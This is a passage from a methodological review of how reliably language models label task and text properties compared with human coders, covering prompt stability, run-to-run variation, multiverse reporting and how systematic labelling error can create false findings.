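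*The Potential Impact of Disruptive AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (2025) compares GPT-4o with 24 human annotators on simpler properties of 77 job tasks, such as whether the work is mental or physical. Agreement was moderate to high. Three of the researchers then settled the disputed labels and concluded that GPT-4o had done better than the annotators. They sided with GPT-4o in 82% of disputes about whether a task is predictable, but in only 52% of disputes about whether it is mental or physical. That nearly even split does little to show that GPT-4o's mental-versus-physical labels were accurate.

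### The same kind of rating with newer models

Occupational exposure scores depended heavily on which model produced them. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the same codebook and tasks to three newer models. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between models, and agreement was as low as 57%. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, the study covered GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4.5 and the original GPT-4. Claude rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini rated them much lower.

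*Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025, since updated with newer models) compares nine language models' ratings of 44 work activities in each of 25 groups of occupations. The models were GLM 5.2, Gemini Pro 1.5, 2.5 and 3.1, and GPT 5.6 Luna, 5.5, 5.4, 5.1 and 4o. The researchers combined the ratings with a survey of how important each activity is in British workers' jobs. Rank correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, but the share of British jobs that scored above 0.5 varied from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model.

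These results are compatible. If one model scores many jobs at about 0.45 and another scores every job 0.1 higher, the order stays the same but all those jobs move above 0.5. A model's labels may therefore be good enough to test whether AI systems do worse on more novel tasks, but not to report that 30% of a benchmark is novel.

Models from the same company can agree less with each other than models from different companies do. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) reports a mean weighted kappa of 0.69 between eight models that rated job tasks for exposure. Older versions of two of the models, Llama and Nova, gave scores about 0.1 lower on average. For whole job roles, the old and new versions' scores correlated at 0.54 for Llama and 0.36 for Nova, compared with 0.68 for two current models from different companies.

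*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) used three of the newest models in this literature, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3, to score nearly 18,000 job tasks. They scored a related property, how far AI could learn each task through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). On an initial yes-or-no test, each pair of models agreed for 94 to 95% of tasks. Among tasks that passed, GLM-5.3 gave an average score of 60, and the other two gave 52. The models' scores correlated at 0.85 to 0.89 with the human exposure ratings from 2023. These correlations are not directly comparable with GPT-4's 0.59, because they involve a different property and a restricted set of tasks.

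Models also differ in how leniently they grade. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), workers found 61% of a set of AI responses to job tasks acceptable, while models accepted anywhere from 3% to 98%, depending on the model.

### How long a task takes a person

Human completion time is one of the few task properties for which researchers can check a model's labels against recorded values. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) describes such a check on 1,000 software tasks. The tasks came from tickets in JIRA, a tool programmers use to track their work, and each had a developer's time estimate and a record of the time actually spent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated the time from each ticket's title and description.

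| Estimates compared with recorded times | Spearman correlation | Pearson correlation of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, given ten examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Anthropic describes Claude's estimates as only slightly worse than the developers'. That is fair for the Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the tasks. The gap is larger on a log scale, where the developers' estimates account for about 45% of the variance in recorded times and Claude's for about 21%. But estimating was harder for Claude, because the developers knew the code and had seen how long similar tasks took.

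Claude also tended to overestimate the length of short tasks and underestimate the length of long ones. Neither correlation would reveal this. For example, both would be 1 if a model estimated 20 minutes for a 10-minute task, 40 minutes for a 40-minute task and 80 minutes for a 160-minute task. Some of this compression is reasonable when the model has little information, because the best guess from a vague title is close to the average. But estimates used as labels would still make the tasks in a benchmark look more similar in length than they are.

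METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) reports a much higher correlation, 0.83, between the logarithms of GPT-5's time estimates and those of humans. GPT-5 read summaries of programming sessions in which METR staff had used an AI coding agent, and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. On average, its estimates were within a factor of two to three of the human ones, and most were too long.

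The note compares its correlation of 0.83 with the 0.67 and 0.46 from the JIRA test, but the two tests differ greatly. GPT-5 saw the code that the session produced, whereas Claude saw only a request. METR's human figures were also estimates, so the correlation measures how closely GPT-5's estimates track the staff's. There were only 34 human estimates, from five people, and even if they were fully independent, a 95% interval for the correlation would run from about 0.68 to 0.91. The JIRA result is better evidence of accuracy, and the METR result suggests that a model estimates better when it can see a solution.

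### Search tasks and software tasks

The clearest early success in coding a task property came from *Enhancing Human Annotation* (Zendel, Culpepper and colleagues, 2024), in which GPT-4 coded 180 search tasks by the kind of thinking they require. "Remember" tasks require finding a fact, such as how Eva Perón died, "understand" tasks require interpreting and summarising information, and "analyze" tasks require breaking a subject into parts and building an overview. Each task came with a short backstory that explained what the searcher wanted. The four researchers who wrote the backstories had already labelled the tasks for an earlier study.

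Ordinal alpha was 0.83 among the four people, 0.82 to 0.84 between pairs of them, and 0.81 to 0.89 between GPT-4 and each person. This is a fair test because it compares GPT-4 with individuals rather than with their consensus. By this measure, GPT-4 was as good a coder as any of the four.

The researchers also tested models on the 107 tasks that all four people had labelled alike. GPT-4 gave the same label on 102 of them, and in all five errors it confused "understand" with "analyze". This score overstates the model's overall accuracy, since the test leaves out every task that people found difficult. A simple classifier using only the backstory's word count matched 83 of the 107 labels, although the researchers had fitted it to the same tasks. The older model GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-4 and was far more sensitive to the prompt.

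Researchers have also trained a model to label software tasks. SWE-rebench, a large collection of programming tasks from public code repositories, fine-tuned a Qwen model on human ratings of an earlier set of tasks, including each task's difficulty and how clearly it was described, and then used the model to label the new tasks. This makes sense when many human labels already exist. But the model learns the annotators' habits along with the definitions, including any mistakes they shared, so its agreement with more labels from the same annotators is weak evidence that it is right. A property such as novelty, which has hardly any human labels, would need a new training set first.

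### Recoding 14 political science studies

For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Kentaro Nakamura, Jing Ling Tan and George Yean recoded texts from 14 published political science studies. They chose one yes-or-no concept from each study, such as whether a text is about taxes or uses emotive rhetoric, and drew 100 texts at random. All three were doctoral students, and each coded every text separately, without discussing difficult cases.

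Thirteen models applied the same codebooks. The seven open-weight models were Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and GPT-OSS 20B. The other six were GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6.

The students' agreement with one another ranged from an alpha of 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric. The table splits the studies into halves by how well the students agreed. It leaves out Mistral 7B, the oldest model, which did worse than the rest.

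| Average alpha | Students with each other | Models with students |
|---|---|---|
| Seven studies with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven studies with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The first row is more impressive because the students applied the concepts fairly consistently, and the best models agreed with the students as well as the students agreed with each other. In the second row, every model did at least as well as the students, but alphas of 0.28 to 0.44 are too low for almost any use.

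The students had no training, no pilot round and no chance to resolve their disagreements. Nakamura, Tan and Yean chose this design so that people and models would have the same information, but acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more. They had also reconstructed the codebooks from the published articles with help from GPT-5.5, which was also one of the coders.

To address some of these concerns, they repeated the exercise on three datasets with detailed codebooks written by other researchers. One dataset labels whether sentences are nostalgic. Its original coders had an average alpha of 0.56 with each other, while GPT-5.5 reached 0.54 with those coders and Gemma 3 27B reached 0.57. Another dataset covers political violence in Pakistan and is the source of Halterman and Keith's definition of "riot". GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.64 and 0.67 with its original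 labels, compared with 0.46 for the students. The best models therefore followed a complicated codebook of 12 categories better than untrained people did, but their agreement with the original labels still fell short of Krippendorff's standard of 0.80.

### Disagreement on the same texts

Models tended to match human labels less often on texts that people disagreed about. Nakamura, Tan and Yean set aside one student at a time and checked whether the other two agreed on each text. In the seven studies with higher human agreement, the models' labels matched those of the student set aside about 89% of the time when the other two agreed, and 66% when they didn't. In the other seven studies, the match fell from 81% to 65%. Random slips by the students alone would not explain why the models did worse on those texts.

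For two of the studies, the researchers then brought in specialists, two in climate security and three in fiscal policy. For each study, the specialists coded the 10 texts on which the models agreed most and the 10 on which they agreed least. The table shows how often members of each group gave the same label.

| Texts | Specialists | Students | Models | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models agreed most | 93% | 93% | 99% | 60% |
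| Models agreed least | 60% | 60% | 57% | 66% |

The drop in agreement among the models is expected, because the researchers selected the texts by how much the models disagreed. Agreement among the specialists also dropped, which the selection did not guarantee, so disagreement between models can point to tasks that experts would also dispute.

The crowd workers were part of a group of 165 Americans recruited online, each of whom coded 20 texts from one study. They agreed with the students much less than the models did, even on easy texts. This is a strong argument for using a model when a researcher's realistic alternative is a paid crowd.

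Nakamura, Tan and Yean conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in the texts or the codebook. Their data fit that explanation, but people can also disagree because a text is difficult and some of them get it wrong. The specialists' results favour ambiguity, since expertise did little to reduce disagreement about the disputed texts. However, this evidence is limited because it comes from only five specialists and 40 texts.

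Rewriting a codebook provides better evidence. In one of the studies, students coded whether texts discuss an adversary's domestic politics, and their alpha was only 0.27. The researchers then added clearer definitions, rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance on mixed cases. When the students coded the same texts again, their alpha rose to 0.64, and several recent models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the students.

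Part of the students' improvement may come from having seen the texts before and having written the new rules themselves. The models also improved, without any memory of the texts or part in discussing the rules, which suggests that the new wording itself helped. Only a test on fresh texts could show how much. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, did worse with the new codebook, perhaps because it was longer and more complicated. A researcher who improves a codebook for people should therefore check that the chosen model also benefits.

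### Ethnography, humanitarian interviews and spoken reasoning

Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) reached a much more negative conclusion in *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*. They used 567 descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures, with a median length of about 650 words. One expert had coded nearly all of 115 features, such as a ritual's purpose and how much it arouses the participants. They tested Qwen 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B, GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek V3.1, GPT-5 Nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Perplexity Sonar. DeepSeek V3.1 had the highest average F1, at 0.41, followed closely by GPT-OSS 120B.

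A second set of six features covered behaviour in unison, such as singing or marching together. Two people also coded each ritual for these features. Average kappa was 0.57 between the two people but only 0.23 between models. The people were cautious, reporting a feature in only 4% of the cases where it was absent but missing it in 51% of the cases where it was present. Most of the models instead tended to report features that were absent. They did this more with longer texts, probably because longer texts contain more passages that superficially resemble a feature. Software tasks often come with long instructions and many files, so a model coding them may report absent features too.

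*Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with human coders on 150 transcripts in which refugees described what they lacked. Two experienced coders assigned each transcript to one of nine categories by its main need, such as food or physical safety. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.94, and a lead researcher settled the few disputes. The researchers then tested 20 models from Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI in 46 configurations, 32 of which reached an alpha of at least 0.80 with the final human labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest alpha, at 0.92, and Mistral Large 3 had the lowest, at 0.17.

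When the 14 models that the researchers examined more closely made mistakes, they usually chose another need that the speaker had presented as important, and rarely one that wasn't in the transcript.

Letting a model reason before it answered made a large difference:

| Model | Alpha without reasoning | Alpha with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
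| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.73 | 0.87 |

These results probably overstate how well models would code real interviews. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the transcripts from outlines that specified the speaker's main need, so nearly every relevant transcript had an intended answer. Real people may have two equally urgent needs or none they can name. The researchers did try to make the transcripts difficult by adding indirect speech, slang and competing needs. They work with KoboToolbox, which is developing AI coding tools for humanitarian organisations, and they disclose this interest.

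In a study of spoken reasoning, every model agreed with human coders less than the human coders agreed with each other. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded people as they tried to combine four numbers into 24 by arithmetic. Coders turned each transcript into a graph of the combinations the person had considered, in order. Two of the researchers coded 50 transcripts. The researchers compared graphs by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one graph into another, adjusted for size.

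The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, Qwen 3 235B, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model's graphs were significantly further from the two people's graphs than the people's graphs were from each other. For the best three models, though, these distances overlapped a lot with the distances between the two people's graphs. The people also had advantages, since they could look at a drawing of each graph and belonged to the team that had designed the scheme and written the worked examples.

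Wurgaft and colleagues decided that Claude's graphs were good enough to use. A person needed more than eight hours to code 50 transcripts, while Claude coded all 4,947 in under two hours for $74. Whether that saving justifies lower agreement depends on the analysis. The researchers mainly wanted overall patterns, such as how often people try multiplication, and occasional mistakes in single graphs may have little effect on those.

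### Why the results differ

Models' accuracy depends heavily on the kind of property. In the ethnographic study, the best models had an F1 above 0.60 for a ritual's function and for movements such as dancing, which the texts usually state outright. F1 was below 0.30 for psychological discomfort and arousal, which a reader has to infer. Agreement between human coders varied in a similar way. On the search tasks, the four researchers' kappa was 0.91 for "remember" and 0.46 for "analyze". Among task properties, novelty is more likely than internet access to require inference.

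Agreement between models and people on text quality also varies by property. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models with people on 20 datasets, most of them about the quality of texts or answers. No model was best on every property. Even across 63 closely related properties of grammar, GPT-4o's kappa averaged 0.47, with a spread of 0.22 either way.

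The codebooks differed just as much. The models in the humanitarian study received the same full definitions as the human coders, including rules for choosing between competing needs. The models in the ethnographic study received only a short description of each feature, and Goodall and colleagues acknowledge that detailed codebooks with examples might have helped. In the political science study, rewriting one codebook more than doubled the students' alpha, so inadequate instructions may explain some of the failures in ethnography.

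The human coders used for comparison also varied in reliability. The humanitarian coders were experienced and agreed almost perfectly, so a model had to be very good to match their reliability. The political science students had no training and often disagreed, which made them easier to match. A researcher should therefore look at the human alpha before the model's, because matching an alpha of 0.3 is weak evidence that a model is reliable.

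Human coders' expertise may also affect how well models agree with them. Bavaresco and colleagues found that all their models agreed more with non-experts than with experts on graded judgments. They speculate that non-experts may rely on superficial features, as models do. The political science study found the reverse for crowd workers, who agreed little with the other coders or with each other. Inattention is a likely reason, since their agreement was only 60% on texts that the other groups found easy.

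Newer and larger models usually do better, but that explains only part of the difference between studies. GPT-OSS 120B had an alpha of 0.88 on the humanitarian transcripts but an F1 of 0.41 on the 115 ritual features. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did well on the transcripts and poorly on the ritual features. The instructions may have contributed to the poor ritual results, because the prompt for the ritual features told models to return only a number. If that kept some models from reasoning first, the humanitarian results suggest that it could have lowered their scores a lot.

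Finally, the choice of statistic can make similar results look different. For the search tasks, the original study reported a kappa of 0.66 between the four people, while Zendel and colleagues reported an alpha of 0.83 for the same labels. The kappa ignores the order of the levels, while the alpha takes it into account. The r_WG of 0.86 for GPT-4o on ADeLe is a third statistic and cannot be ranked against either.

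The ethnographic results look less extreme after a similar adjustment. When a feature is rare, kappa is close to F1 for the "present" label. The two people's kappa of 0.57 on behaviour in unison, with 89% raw agreement, corresponds to an F1 slightly above 0.6. GPT-5 Nano, the best model on those six features, had an F1 of 0.54. It was worse than a person, but by much less than the gap between the people's kappa of 0.57 and the models' 0.23 suggests. The models' kappa is an average over all pairs of models, including a small Llama model that reported nearly every feature as present.

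Studies take months, and models change faster than that. The newest model that any of these studies compared directly with people using the same codebook is GPT-5.5, from April 2026. Results for later models, such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, mostly show how well models agree with each other. A researcher who wants to use a newer model to code novelty or ease of checking therefore has to measure its reliability on a sample of the benchmark's own tasks. The published results are most useful for deciding how to divide the human coders' time, with the largest samples going to properties that a coder has to infer and tasks with long descriptions.

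## Testing whether labels survive a change of prompt, run or model

A model whose labels match the human coders' labels on a sample has passed a test of one version, with one prompt, on one occasion. Someone who rewords the prompt or repeats the coding a month later might get different labels. They can change for four reasons:

- The model may label a task differently when it codes the task again with the same prompt.
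- The researcher may reword the prompt, reorder the properties or ask for fewer of them at a time.
- The model may see more or less information, such as the task text alone, the files in the task's environment or a reference solution.
- The company may update the model, or the researcher may switch to another one.

A test should change one of these at a time, or it can't show which one moved the labels.

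Labels should stay the same after a rerun or a faithful paraphrase of the prompt, but they may change when the model is shown different information. For example, a reference solution may reveal that a routine-looking task depends on an unusual trick, so its novelty label should change. If many labels change when the model sees the solution, the task text was probably not enough to code the property. The solution can also mislead a coder, since a clever idea often looks obvious once it is written down.

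### Why temperature zero is not enough

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and at temperature zero, the least random setting, it always picks the most probable one. Even at this setting, the same prompt may produce different labels on different runs, although in theory it should not.

Rounding is one reason a model can give different labels when the same prompt is run again. If a computer rounds every result to a whole number, (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 1000, but 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 1001. Language models round far more finely, but the order of additions still affects their results slightly. That order can depend on how many requests a server processes together. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, drawing on work by Thinking Machines Lab, a calculation can repeat exactly for a given batch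 of requests and still vary for users, who don't control which batch their requests join.

A tiny difference in calculation can change a model's answer when two tokens are almost equally likely. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another run they had 46.64% and 46.65%. The two answers could differ from that word on. Models that reason at length have more opportunities to diverge. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. On a set of competition mathematics problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, compared with under 2 points for the two models that did not reason at length. The variation on these problems disappeared when the models calculated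 with 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones.

Researchers who run an open-weight model themselves can remove this variation, but doing so slows the model down. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab got identical output from 1,000 runs of a small Qwen model, but throughput fell by about 61.5%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later version. Fixing the random seed doesn't remove the variation, because the seed controls the random draws and not the rounding.

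Many recent models don't let users set the temperature. Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, a guide for web developers, reports that the newest Claude models and OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 on reject the setting, while Gemini silently ignores it. A researcher could therefore report a temperature of zero that the model never used.

A model's labels can be perfectly repeatable and still uncertain. If it gives "novel" a probability of 51% and "not novel" 49%, it will answer "novel" every time at temperature zero. Repeated runs at a higher temperature, such as 1, would split almost evenly between the two labels.

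### How much labels vary in practice

*Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) advised researchers to write several paraphrases of a prompt, code part of the data with each, and compare the labels using Krippendorff's alpha. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg turned this into a standard procedure in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024). They calculate one alpha with repeated runs of the same prompt as the coders, and another with different paraphrases as the coders.

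The procedure was tested on 12 codings of political texts, mostly with the old model GPT-3.5. Most of the codings were highly repeatable over 30 runs with a fixed prompt. But alpha fell below 0.8 or varied widely after fairly mild paraphrasing for several codings, including the tone of news articles and the issue voters considered most important. The prompt for news articles asked whether the tone was "positive or negative" but also offered "neutral" as an answer, and this contradiction may have caused some of the instability.

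When coding the voters' issues, GPT-3.5 often failed to answer in the required format, and agreement rose sharply once Barrie and colleagues removed the malformed answers. Removing them hardly helped with the least stable coding, which was guessing how people voted from profiles that left out their party and ideology. The newer GPT-4o-mini was about as unstable on this coding, although it did better on others. A model asked to judge a software task's novelty from a short description may also lack the facts it needs, and a better prompt won't supply them.

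*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that newer models can also grade the same answers differently from one run to the next. The study ran three open-weight models three times each with identical prompts. When the models judged whether summaries were faithful to their sources, alpha between the runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.79 for Qwen 3. When they chose the better of two conversations, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.56. These figures don't carry over directly to task properties, and a label such as internet access should be far more stable.

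Haldar and Hockenmaier also took a majority vote across the three runs, which raised accuracy on the summaries by 1 to 3 percentage points over a single run. Turning off random sampling lowered accuracy slightly, but by no more than the usual difference between runs. A majority vote is therefore a sensible default when the budget allows it, though it can only remove errors that vary from run to run.

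The number of properties in a prompt also affects accuracy. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, had eight models code tweets on 1, 4, 10 or 25 properties at once. With up to 10 properties, accuracy stayed within 2.2 percentage points of coding one at a time for every model except GPT-5-nano. With 25, accuracy fell by 1.6 to 6.1 points for seven models and by 15.5 for GPT-5-nano. Padding a four-property prompt to the length of the 25-property prompt did not lower accuracy, so the drop came from the number of properties rather than the amount of text.

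A prompt like the LessWrong one, with 29 factors, may lose more accuracy because software tasks are longer than tweets. Individual labels can also change while average accuracy stays the same. Two sets of yes-or-no labels can both be 85% correct and still differ on 30% of tasks if their errors fall on different tasks.

The effects are sometimes much larger. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) reports that choices such as the model and the wording of the prompt shifted results by 12 to 85 percentage points in demonstrations on fairly simple business texts.

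### A stability test

A researcher can run the following test once the codebook is frozen:

1. Draw a fixed sample of about 100 tasks, with enough examples of the rare labels.
2. Code the sample five times with the planned prompt.
3. Write four paraphrases of the prompt before seeing any results, and have a second person check that they keep every rule. Code the sample twice with each.
4. Put the properties in two other orders, and code the sample twice with each order.
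5. Code the sample twice with one property per call.
6. Code the sample twice with the environment added, and twice with the reference solution added as well.
7. Code the sample twice with another model or version.

Every condition needs at least two runs. Otherwise, the researcher can't tell whether a paraphrase changed a label or the model would have changed it anyway. Each call should contain only one task, because other tasks in the prompt can influence the label. In the study by Pipal and colleagues, several models coded tweet topics more accurately when they saw many tweets together, possibly because the other tweets helped them judge the boundaries between categories.

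For a codebook with 25 properties, the whole test takes 7,300 calls, of which 5,000 are for coding one property per call. Limiting that step to the three most important properties cuts the total to 2,900.

For each property, the analysis needs alpha, calculated first between runs of the same condition and then between conditions, and the flip rate, which is the share of tasks whose label differs between two runs. With more than two runs, the researcher should average the flip rate over all pairs of runs. The share of tasks that ever change is misleading because it grows with the number of runs. If a task gets a 1 in 90% of runs, two runs will differ 18% of the time, but ten runs will include at least one difference about 65% of the time.

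### A worked example

Suppose a model codes 100 tasks for whether they require a novel idea, twice with one prompt and twice with a paraphrase of it.

| Labels with prompt A | Labels with prompt B | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Novel both times | Novel both times | 18 |
| Not novel both times | Not novel both times | 62 |
| Not novel both times | Novel both times | 12 |
| Novel once (twice in run 1 only, twice in run 2 only) | Novel both times | 4 |
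| Not novel both times | Novel once (twice in run 1 only, twice in run 2 only) | 4 |

Each run with prompt A marks 20 tasks as novel, and each run with prompt B marks 36. The next table shows alpha, calculated with the shortcut for two coders and two labels.

| Comparison | Flip rate | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, first and second run | 4% | 0.88 |
| Prompt B, first and second run | 4% | 0.91 |
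| Prompt A and prompt B, first runs | 16% | 0.61 |

In the last row, 56 of the 200 labels are "novel" and 144 are "not novel". The prompts disagree on 16 tasks, so alpha is 1 − (199 × 16) / (56 × 144), or about 0.61.

Rewording the prompt changes four times as many labels as rerunning it. Every change between the first run of each prompt is from "not novel" to "novel", so prompt B apparently sets a lower threshold for "novel". A researcher who only repeated prompt A would miss this and conclude that the labels were stable. A majority vote over many runs of prompt A wouldn't reveal it either, because the 12 tasks in the third row get the same label every time.

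The next step is to read those 12 tasks. If most of them combine known methods, the codebook probably needs a clearer rule on combinations. After adding it, the researcher should repeat the test on new tasks. Choosing the prompt that gives the more convenient number of novel tasks would leave the ambiguity in place. A changed label doesn't always mean the rules have a gap, though, because rewording the prompt tends to have more effect on texts that people also disagree about.

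Barrie and colleagues use an alpha of 0.8 as a rough guide, not a pass mark. It is reasonable to expect a higher alpha from repeated runs of one prompt, at least for properties a coder can read directly from the task. For paraphrased prompts, 0.8 is a reasonable minimum.

### Stable labels can still be wrong

A stability check can't replace validation, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time. For example, a model that relies on a property's name instead of its definition will pass if all the paraphrases keep the name. Wrong labels can even survive a change of model, since different models share some of their errors. *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* therefore goes too far when it describes a stability check as a possible shortcut around validation.

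Instability is more informative than stability. If two runs give a task different yes-or-no labels and only one label can be right, one of the runs is wrong. In the example, prompts A and B produce different labels on 16% of tasks, so their error rates must average at least 8%. The average could be much higher, because both prompts may produce the same wrong label on other tasks. A stability test can therefore rule out a set of labels before anyone pays human coders, but only a comparison with good reference labels can support it.

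### How the choice of model and prompt can decide the result

When labels depend on the prompt and the model, a study's conclusions can too. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They collected 37 coding jobs from published social science datasets with human labels and had 18 models do each job with five to seven reasonable prompts, producing 13 million labels.

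They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts. One was that tweets that mention Trump are more likely to present content moderation as a problem. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression with the human labels and with each set of model labels. They treated the human result as correct and counted how often the model labels led to a different conclusion about the difference's statistical significance or direction.

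| What a researcher could do by choosing a model and prompt | Share of hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Find a significant difference where the human labels showed none | 94.4% |
| Hide a difference that the human labels showed | 98.1% |
| Find a significant difference in the opposite direction | 68.3% |

These shares are high partly because eighteen models and five prompts give 90 combinations to choose from. If each were an independent test with a 5% chance of a false positive, at least one would give a false positive 99% of the time. Restricting the choice to the seven best models lowered the first two shares to about 70% and 68%, so a researcher who wanted a particular answer could still often find a combination that gave it.

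Even picking a combination without looking at the results led to a wrong conclusion 31% of the time with the best models and 50% with the smallest. These rates average the error rates for hypotheses with and without a real difference, and random labels would score about 53%. GPT-4o's labels produced a false positive for 26% of the hypotheses without a real difference, missed 32% of the real differences, and reversed the direction of 4%.

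In one coding task, some labels led to the wrong conclusion half the time despite an F1 of 0.93. The risk of a wrong conclusion also had no clear relationship with how well the human coders agreed.

The 31% figure probably overstates the risk for a careful study today. The strongest model tested was GPT-4o, and all models had to answer within 20 tokens, which left no room for reasoning. Baumann and colleagues also counted a conclusion as wrong if the human labels gave a p-value of 0.04 and the model labels gave 0.06, although the two results are nearly the same. Error rates were highest close to the 0.05 threshold but remained substantial far from it. Better models do less to reduce the risk of deliberate or half-conscious selection, because every extra prompt is another chance to get the desired result.

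Researchers have even more choice when they study task properties. With 3 models, 5 prompts and 25 properties, they can run 375 tests of whether a property explains AI failures. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about 19 tests would be significant on average even if no property mattered.

### Fixing the configuration and reporting the alternatives

The simplest protection is to decide how the coding will work before seeing how the labels relate to AI performance. A registration should fix not only the hypotheses, as the LessWrong author's did, but also the configuration that produces the labels:

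- the exact model version and its settings, including how much it may reason
- the full prompt, the order of the properties and how many go into each call
- the files and solutions that the model sees
- the number of runs and the rule for combining them
- the treatment of malformed answers and refusals
- the other models and prompts that the study will report

The researcher can still compare prompts freely on pilot tasks, but should then state in the registration how many they tried and why they chose the final one. Agreement with human labels is a good reason to choose a prompt, but a stronger relationship between its labels and AI failures is not.

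The last item on the list matters because a registered configuration can still give a misleading result by chance. Baumann and colleagues recommend reporting the results from all the registered combinations, which is called multiverse analysis. For example, a researcher could plot the estimated effect of novelty for each of 15 combinations of model and prompt. If novelty lowers success rates by 4 to 9 percentage points in all of them, the finding doesn't depend on the configuration. If the estimates range from a 6-point fall to a 5-point rise, the study hasn't established whether novelty raises or lowers success rates, even if the main configuration gave a significant result. The 15 estimates come from the same tasks, so they aren't independent confirmations.

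Deciding which configurations are reasonable takes judgement. Including a model that can't follow the codebook makes a sound result look fragile, while leaving out models after seeing their results allows cherry-picking. The fairest rule is to set a minimum agreement with the human labels in advance and report every configuration that meets it. The report should also include the configurations that fail. When *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) repeated a published text analysis with many methods, several language models returned no usable labels for some prompts or texts, a problem that published studies rarely document.

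The researcher should archive the exact prompts, the model's raw answers, the date of each call and the model version the service reports. The raw answers matter most when the model's owner may withdraw it. They also let readers check whether a label came from the model or from the program that extracted it.

A general model name doesn't identify which model produced the labels, since a company can change the model behind it. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company updated the model behind `chat-latest` on 24 June 2026. A program that used this name before and after that date would have mixed labels from two models without any change to its code. If one benchmark was coded before the update and another after it, a difference between the models could look like a difference between the benchmarks. When a version changes partway through a project, the researcher should recode the fixed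 sample with the new version. If more labels change than changed between two runs of the old version, it is safest to recode all the tasks.

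## Finding systematic error that agreement hides

The mistakes that remain in stable labels can do very different amounts of harm, depending on which tasks they affect.

Suppose AI systems solve 30% of the 300 novel tasks in a benchmark and 60% of the 700 others. A coder finds every novel task, but also labels a random 15% of the others as novel. The tasks labelled novel then have a success rate of 38%, compared with 60% for the rest. The random error has shrunk the gap from 30 percentage points to 22, but it would not tend to create a gap if there were none.

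Systematic error shifts labels in the same direction across many tasks, so averaging more labels does not remove it. If a coder overrates only the mathematics tasks, mathematics will look more demanding than it is. Differential error, whose rate depends on the outcome being studied, is the most dangerous kind because it can make a relationship appear where none exists.

A model's bias can also vary between properties. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), models rated AI responses on several attributes, inflating scores substantially on affective attributes and modestly on cognitive ones. They showed little bias on safety-related attributes, but their ratings there were unreliable. The models were rating responses rather than tasks, but bias in task labels may vary in the same way.

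### How an accurate coder can produce a false finding

Suppose AI systems solve half of a set of 1,000 tasks, 300 of which are novel. Novelty has no effect on success, so the systems solve 150 of the novel tasks and 350 of the other 700. The coder marks every novel task correctly, but it also wrongly marks as novel 5% of the other tasks that the systems solved (about 18) and 25% of those they failed (about 88).

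| | Solved | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled novel | 168 | 238 | 41% |
| Labelled not novel | 332 | 262 | 56% |

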